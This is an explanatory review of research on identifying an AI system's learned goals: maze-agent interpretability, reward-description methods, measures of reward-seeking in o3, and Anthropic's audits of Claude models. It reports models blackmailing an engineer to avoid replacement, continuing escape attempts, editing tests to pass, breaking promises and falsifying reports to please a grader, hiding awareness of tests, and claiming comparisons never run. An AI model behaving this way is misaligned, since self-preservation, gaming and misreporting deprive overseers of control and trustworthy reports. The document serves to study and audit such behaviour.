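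The researchers first studied behaviour, using about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reached a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the corner to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, which is a little over a third fewer errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after allowing for the number of steps. Nearby cheese therefore seems to attract the mouse even when the path to it is long, whereas an agent that planned its route would have little reason to care about straight-line distance.

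They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activity that roughly maps onto the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. (A new position does not always call for a new move, so nobody should expect 100%.)

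Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot. They scored success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead to the target, so a path of three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.6. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that they had not found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest targets.

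These interventions identify part of the learned goal. Finding the channels that track the cheese would not have been enough, since a network that avoided cheese would also have to track it. Redirecting the mouse showed that it approached whatever the channels marked. But the researchers found internal activity only for the cheese goal, which matched the reward, and the evidence for the corner goal came from behaviour. Someone who had seen the 11 channels and no mazes with the cheese moved would probably have concluded that training had worked as intended.

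### Describing a language model's reward in words

With a language model, even the developer may not know what the reward favours. The reward often comes from a reward model, so the developer can calculate the reward for any answer without being able to say what earns it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco that translates such a reward into a short list of objectives in plain English. It works in rounds:

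1. A language model reads answers to the same prompts from successive checkpoints and suggests what is changing, for example that the answers are getting longer.
2. Another language model scores the answers on each suggestion. The method picks the suggestion that best explains what the current list has failed to explain about the reward.
3. Further checks reject the suggestion if different judges score it too differently, or if its score does not follow a smooth trend over training.
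4. The next round concentrates on the prompts where the list still explains the reward worst.

For one reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, the list included more specific advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and more permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts (0.08).

To check a list of objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on it and divided the average original reward that model earned by the average earned by a model trained on the original reward. For example, averages of 0.74 and 0.80 give 92.5%. Obj-Disco consistently exceeded 90%, both with publicly available reward models and in tests where the true reward was a known combination of three written objectives.

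That figure can be high even if the list is inaccurate. If the model already averaged 0.70 before training, a list that had no effect in training would still score 87.5%. A list could also lose very little by replacing a true objective with one that usually accompanies it, such as length instead of detail. A comparison by human judges gave a more modest result. The judges saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar of four others. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time and the untrained model 20.6% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

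Chen and colleagues also ran the method 34 times on the helpfulness reward, and it listed an undesirable incentive in 58.8% of runs. Checking against a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1%, and asking a language model to describe the trends never did. Nobody had a list of the reward model's true incentives, so these figures show how often each method reported an undesirable incentive, not how often it was correct. The intermediate checkpoints seemed to help. The method found a serious undesirable behaviour in three of four runs with all the checkpoints and in one of four with only the first and last, though four runs are very few.

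Obj-Disco gives an approximate description of the reward, using outputs rather than internal activity. It also needs the reward's scores, so someone who had only the trained model could not use it. Rafailov and colleagues' log-ratio formula does not need those scores, but it produces numbers instead of descriptions. Neither method identifies the learned goal. Applied to the coin agent's training, Obj-Disco could list "gets the coin" or "reaches the end of the level", since both fit the scores perfectly.

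### Signals of reward in a model's activity

Internal activity could add evidence here if a trained model represented its reward, or the grader that assigns it. Xu and colleagues' value neurons helped to predict correct answers, but the researchers had supplied the reward themselves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings by Anthropic that concern the grader more directly.

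In a sample of reinforcement-learning episodes from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5%, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Interpreting that figure requires knowing the monitor's false-alarm rate. In Claude Fable 5, probes could separate environments that were easy to exploit for reward from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

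The steering result is the stronger evidence, because it shows that the activity affects what the model does. But many disturbances would worsen the model's performance and so lower its reward. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by also silencing randomly chosen units, which barely affected accuracy. The equivalent control here would be to steer the model by the same amount in random directions. Even a perfect detector of grader awareness would not identify the model's goal, since a model can notice that someone is grading it and still do what the user asked. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat these findings as evidence of awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

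Activity can also help to predict what a known training set will teach. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Values related to safety became stronger when the model learned from example answers and weaker when it later learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They measured the differences in activity that these pairs produced and compared them with the model's values. The comparison required no training and predicted how the values would change with a rank correlation of 0.741 (1 would mean a perfect ranking). The reverse inference, from learned values to training data, would be harder because many different sets of answers could strengthen the same value.

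*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses about how language-model agents change during reinforcement learning, and tests them with automated evaluations and user studies. The method can reveal a change in strategy that does not show up in the reward figures, but it does not by itself show whether the new strategy is what the reward favoured, a side effect of learning something else, or a step towards some goal.

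### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader's approval is harder to separate from good work than a coin is from its usual location, because during training the grader usually rewards what the developer wanted. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, which they chose because it was striking, a late checkpoint of o3 answered 4 when given a request for a random odd number along with stray data describing a grader that rewarded even ones.

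Planting a belief about the grader alone turned out not to work. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code, it may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore plant two opposing beliefs. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

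gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

If the two rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of about zero. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how an AI responds, so the model cannot copy the behaviour from them.

They first tried the measure on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to the model itself, which had learned its aim less firmly than the others and had leaned towards the grader before training. Its gap had still moved towards users after training. The measure is therefore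 more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for deciding whom a single model aims to please.

A further experiment used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests. For a choice between two ways of writing loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

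The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely been better at absorbing documents. The grader's advantage clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

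The same thing happened in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
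|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. Højmark and colleagues use them for coding style because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Here the gap is much larger at the late checkpoint on both scales. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

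This evidence about the learned goal comes entirely from behaviour. The method does not look at internal activity, so it can't show how the model represents its grader. It also doesn't identify the reward, which OpenAI already had, and the preferences in the documents were invented. The more purely a model pursues whatever its grader rewards, the less can be inferred from its goal about the particular reward that trained it, because two such models could have trained on quite different rewards and still share the goal of satisfying the grader.

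Even the learned goal is only partly identified. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and so protect some other aim, and both motives would produce the same gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motivations are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its behaviour. The failed replication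 is therefore weak evidence about Olmo's goals, but it is a good reason not to assume that every model trained this way resembles o3.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. These measurements could help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One hypothesis that needs testing, from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

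Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes and can succeed in each one either through a habit suited to that episode's environment or by working out what the grader rewards. If every episode uses the same environment, training can reinforce one habit up to 1,000 times. If the episodes are split evenly among 100 environments, training can reinforce each habit at most 10 times, but it can still reinforce reasoning about the grader up to 1,000 times, because that reasoning works in every environment.

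In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start, the variety of training required rises by a roughly constant factor. The model is deliberately simplified, and the o3 checkpoints cannot confirm it because they come from a single run, so more and less varied training cannot be compared. A direct test would train copies of one model for equally long, some on few environments and others on many, then measure the grader gap in each.

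If the hypothesis is right, training in more varied environments, which worked for the coin agent, could make approval-seeking worse. Spreading out the coins worked because running to the wall no longer always earned the reward. Seeking the grader's approval earns reward in every environment where the model judges its grader correctly, so adding more of those environments would not discourage it.

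## Audits of released language models, whose goals are not known in advance

A developer can examine a language model for hidden goals before releasing it, much as investigators do in an auditing game. Unlike in the game, nobody planted a goal in the model, so the investigators cannot check their conclusions against a known answer. Developers describe these examinations in system cards, which report how they tested a model, and sometimes in separate risk reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of such examinations since May 2025.

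When a model's goals are not known in advance, investigators can check a finding in two ways. They can change the internal activity they have identified and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, or they can use the finding to predict what the model will do in a new situation. How much checking a finding needs depends on what it is supposed to show.

| Finding | Example | Evidence needed |
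|---|---|---|
| A concept | Some activity differs between tests and real use | The difference also appears in new conversations |
| A disposition | The model behaves better when it registers a test | Altering that activity changes the behaviour |
| A goal | The model behaves well in tests to avoid being retrained | It pursues that end by different means in different situations |

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a clear case of a disposition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a released model. The model answered all 129 questions in a two-choice quiz correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to shift the model's attention away from the correct choice. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. This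 result identifies a cause of the wrong answers, but it does not show that the model had the goal of preventing harm. A model with that goal would presumably also try to prevent harm in other ways, such as warning someone.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect such a goal half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If it would detect the goal 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the detection rate for unplanned goals. Success rates on planted objectives are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on how the researchers planted the objective.

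### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic included a pilot alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and acknowledged that hidden goals are, by definition, difficult to test for. The researchers interviewed the model, gave it chances to misbehave in simulated settings, and reviewed its behaviour during reinforcement learning and early use. They made only light use of the model's internal activity and left out most of their interpretability tools.

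They also tried to elicit statements of the model's goals, for example by writing the opening of its reasoning for it. The goals stated in the outputs of early snapshots ranged from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. Those from the final model were usually harmless, such as being a helpful assistant. Some of the early statements seemed to echo published transcripts of research on deceptive models, which were in the training data, so a model's stated goals may not be the ones it pursues.

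The model's behaviour also had more than one possible explanation. In one scenario, it read in a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Pursuing survival by different means is some evidence of a goal. But the model did this only when a situation threatened its continued operation and prompted it to think about self-preservation, and there was no sign that this behaviour affected more ordinary work.

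A similar doubt applies to escape attempts. The model rarely started an unauthorised escape, but it generally continued one that it believed was already under way. Anthropic attributed this willingness to continue to excessive deference to instructions, which in effect came from an earlier copy of the model. Anthropic concluded that it had found no coherent hidden goals and that the model's lapses did not point to any one goal across contexts. That conclusion rests almost entirely on behaviour, because the assessment did not trace the dispositions it identified to internal activity.

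The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first in which Anthropic used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The model had scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, and researchers suspected that it had recognised the test. They looked for features that grew stronger during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety", and both were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

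When the researchers suppressed these features, the model remarked much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on this line of research, reports a rise of 0% to 8% in one misalignment score. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the experiment as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

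This audit went further than the one for Opus 4 because it used an intervention to link a concept to a disposition. The reason for the disposition is still unclear. The model might behave well to pass the test, or it might be cautious with any email that looks fraudulent, including a real one. Suppressing the features for suspicion would increase misbehaviour in both cases. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by suppressing the same features in ordinary work, where the model has no test to pass.

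### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always appear in its output. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) added natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words.

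According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model's output contained no mention of it. The same method gave a rate of 4% on samples of real use, which is an estimate of its false alarm rate, so a rate just above 5% would mean little by itself. More convincingly, the measured awareness changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's activity or made the tests more realistic. These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track a concept, but they do not show how much the concept affects the model's behavior.

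In the same audit, the descriptions helped the researchers explain why the model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, and led them to faulty examples in the fine-tuning data. Auditors can rarely check an inference from internal activity against a known answer, but they could here because Anthropic had the training data. However, they had traced the source of a habit rather than identified a goal.

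For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the system card, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4a* of that summary, representations of concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic nevertheless found no coherent misaligned goals. The summary's *Overview* also reports that activity representing positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively.

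An active concealment feature is weak evidence that a model aims to conceal something, since the same feature might be active when a model considers a forbidden step and rejects it. A better method is to compare answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did with a model it already knew to be misaligned. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They selected the 100 features that contributed most to the difference, many of which were associated with words such as "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy", and then used steering to test whether each feature affected the behaviour.

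A model can also represent a concept that has little effect on its behaviour. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

By September 2026, AI agents were doing much of the reading in these audits. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator built on Claude went through conversations using natural-language descriptions of the model's activity. It looked for places where the activity differed from what the model said, or went beyond what could be seen in its behaviour. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed.

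| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested |
|---|---|
| Supported an emotionally dependent user well | Someone would grade the conversation |
| Complied with a request it should have refused | The request was a test of whether it would refuse |
| Reasoned at length about a harmful action | It had already decided to act |
| Took a consequential step nobody had requested | The user had approved the step |
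| Reported that one game strategy beat another | It had never run the comparison |

Anthropic concluded that these patterns were consistent with earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. The evidence identifies only concepts, because Anthropic did not report changing any of the activity. Most of the conversations came from an early snapshot, and the investigator examined them because a monitor had flagged them as concerning, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the patterns are in normal use.

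In the game example, the model had no way to run code, so its claim was certainly false. Its activity could help show whether the model represented the claim as false when it made it. The descriptions suggest that it did, but the network that writes them might have inferred this from the context. If the researchers intervened by strengthening the activity and the model withdrew its claim, that would be better evidence that the model itself used the information.

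Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools for reading a model's internal activity help to predict its behaviour. They built a system that finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and records whether the behaviour changes. Agents that had the tools predicted the results no better than agents that only read the conversation. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a version of the same study, notes that these behaviours were simpler than the ones in system cards. Anyone who could run the model could also find the answer by running the edited prompt, whereas auditors tend to use the tools when they have no such check. The tools may therefore be more useful in audits than in this experiment, but auditors cannot assume that a plausible reading of a model's activity predicts what it will do.

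For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic turned the readings into scores from 1 to 10. A score between 2 and 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the concept is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect it to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of test conversations that scored at least 6 for awareness of being tested:

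| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 or more is meant to indicate a disposition, but it depends on a judge model's interpretation of the readings, not on an experiment. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how, or how much, test awareness changes the model's behaviour. In some conversations Mythos 5.1 registered a test and behaved well, and in others it registered a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway. Neither pattern shows what the model would have done if it had not registered a test, so a reader can't tell whether the safety results are too favourable or too harsh.

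Another weakness is the reliance on one family of models. In the pipeline for Mythos 5.1, Claude acted as the investigator and sorted the findings, and the networks that described the internal activity started as copies of the model under study. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that related evaluators may agree because they share assumptions.

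For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2.

### Whether there is one goal to find

None of these audits identified a goal that organises a model's behaviour across situations, possibly because the models have no such goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned from trying to understand networks completely to more immediate safety problems. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. The team also wants to predict what training will do to a model's alignment. Lindsey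 writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model trained to admit its mistakes to customers might still hide them when it writes code. There is then no single answer to whether honesty is its goal. Describing the goal as admitting mistakes to customers and hiding them from programmers only restates what the model does, and doesn't help predict how it would behave as a legal assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits some reward, so a goal is a useful description only if it predicts behaviour in situations that the researchers did not use to infer it. Even the small maze-solving network did not have a single goal, since it tended to move towards both the cheese and the corner.

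A model that is a patchwork of this kind could lack a coherent hidden goal and still behave dangerously in a context that nobody examined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely if it is pervasive, meaning present across contexts. For misalignment that depends on context, the report argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

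Even where alignment training generalises poorly, reinforcement learning on many kinds of task might teach a model something broader, as the growing influence of the grader on o3 suggests. The model could then have a tendency to satisfy graders in every context, even if its character varied between them. Researchers could look for such a tendency by finding the relevant activity in one context, such as coding, and altering it in others, such as giving medical advice or negotiating. If the same change had the predicted effect in all of them, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than finding the same concept in each.
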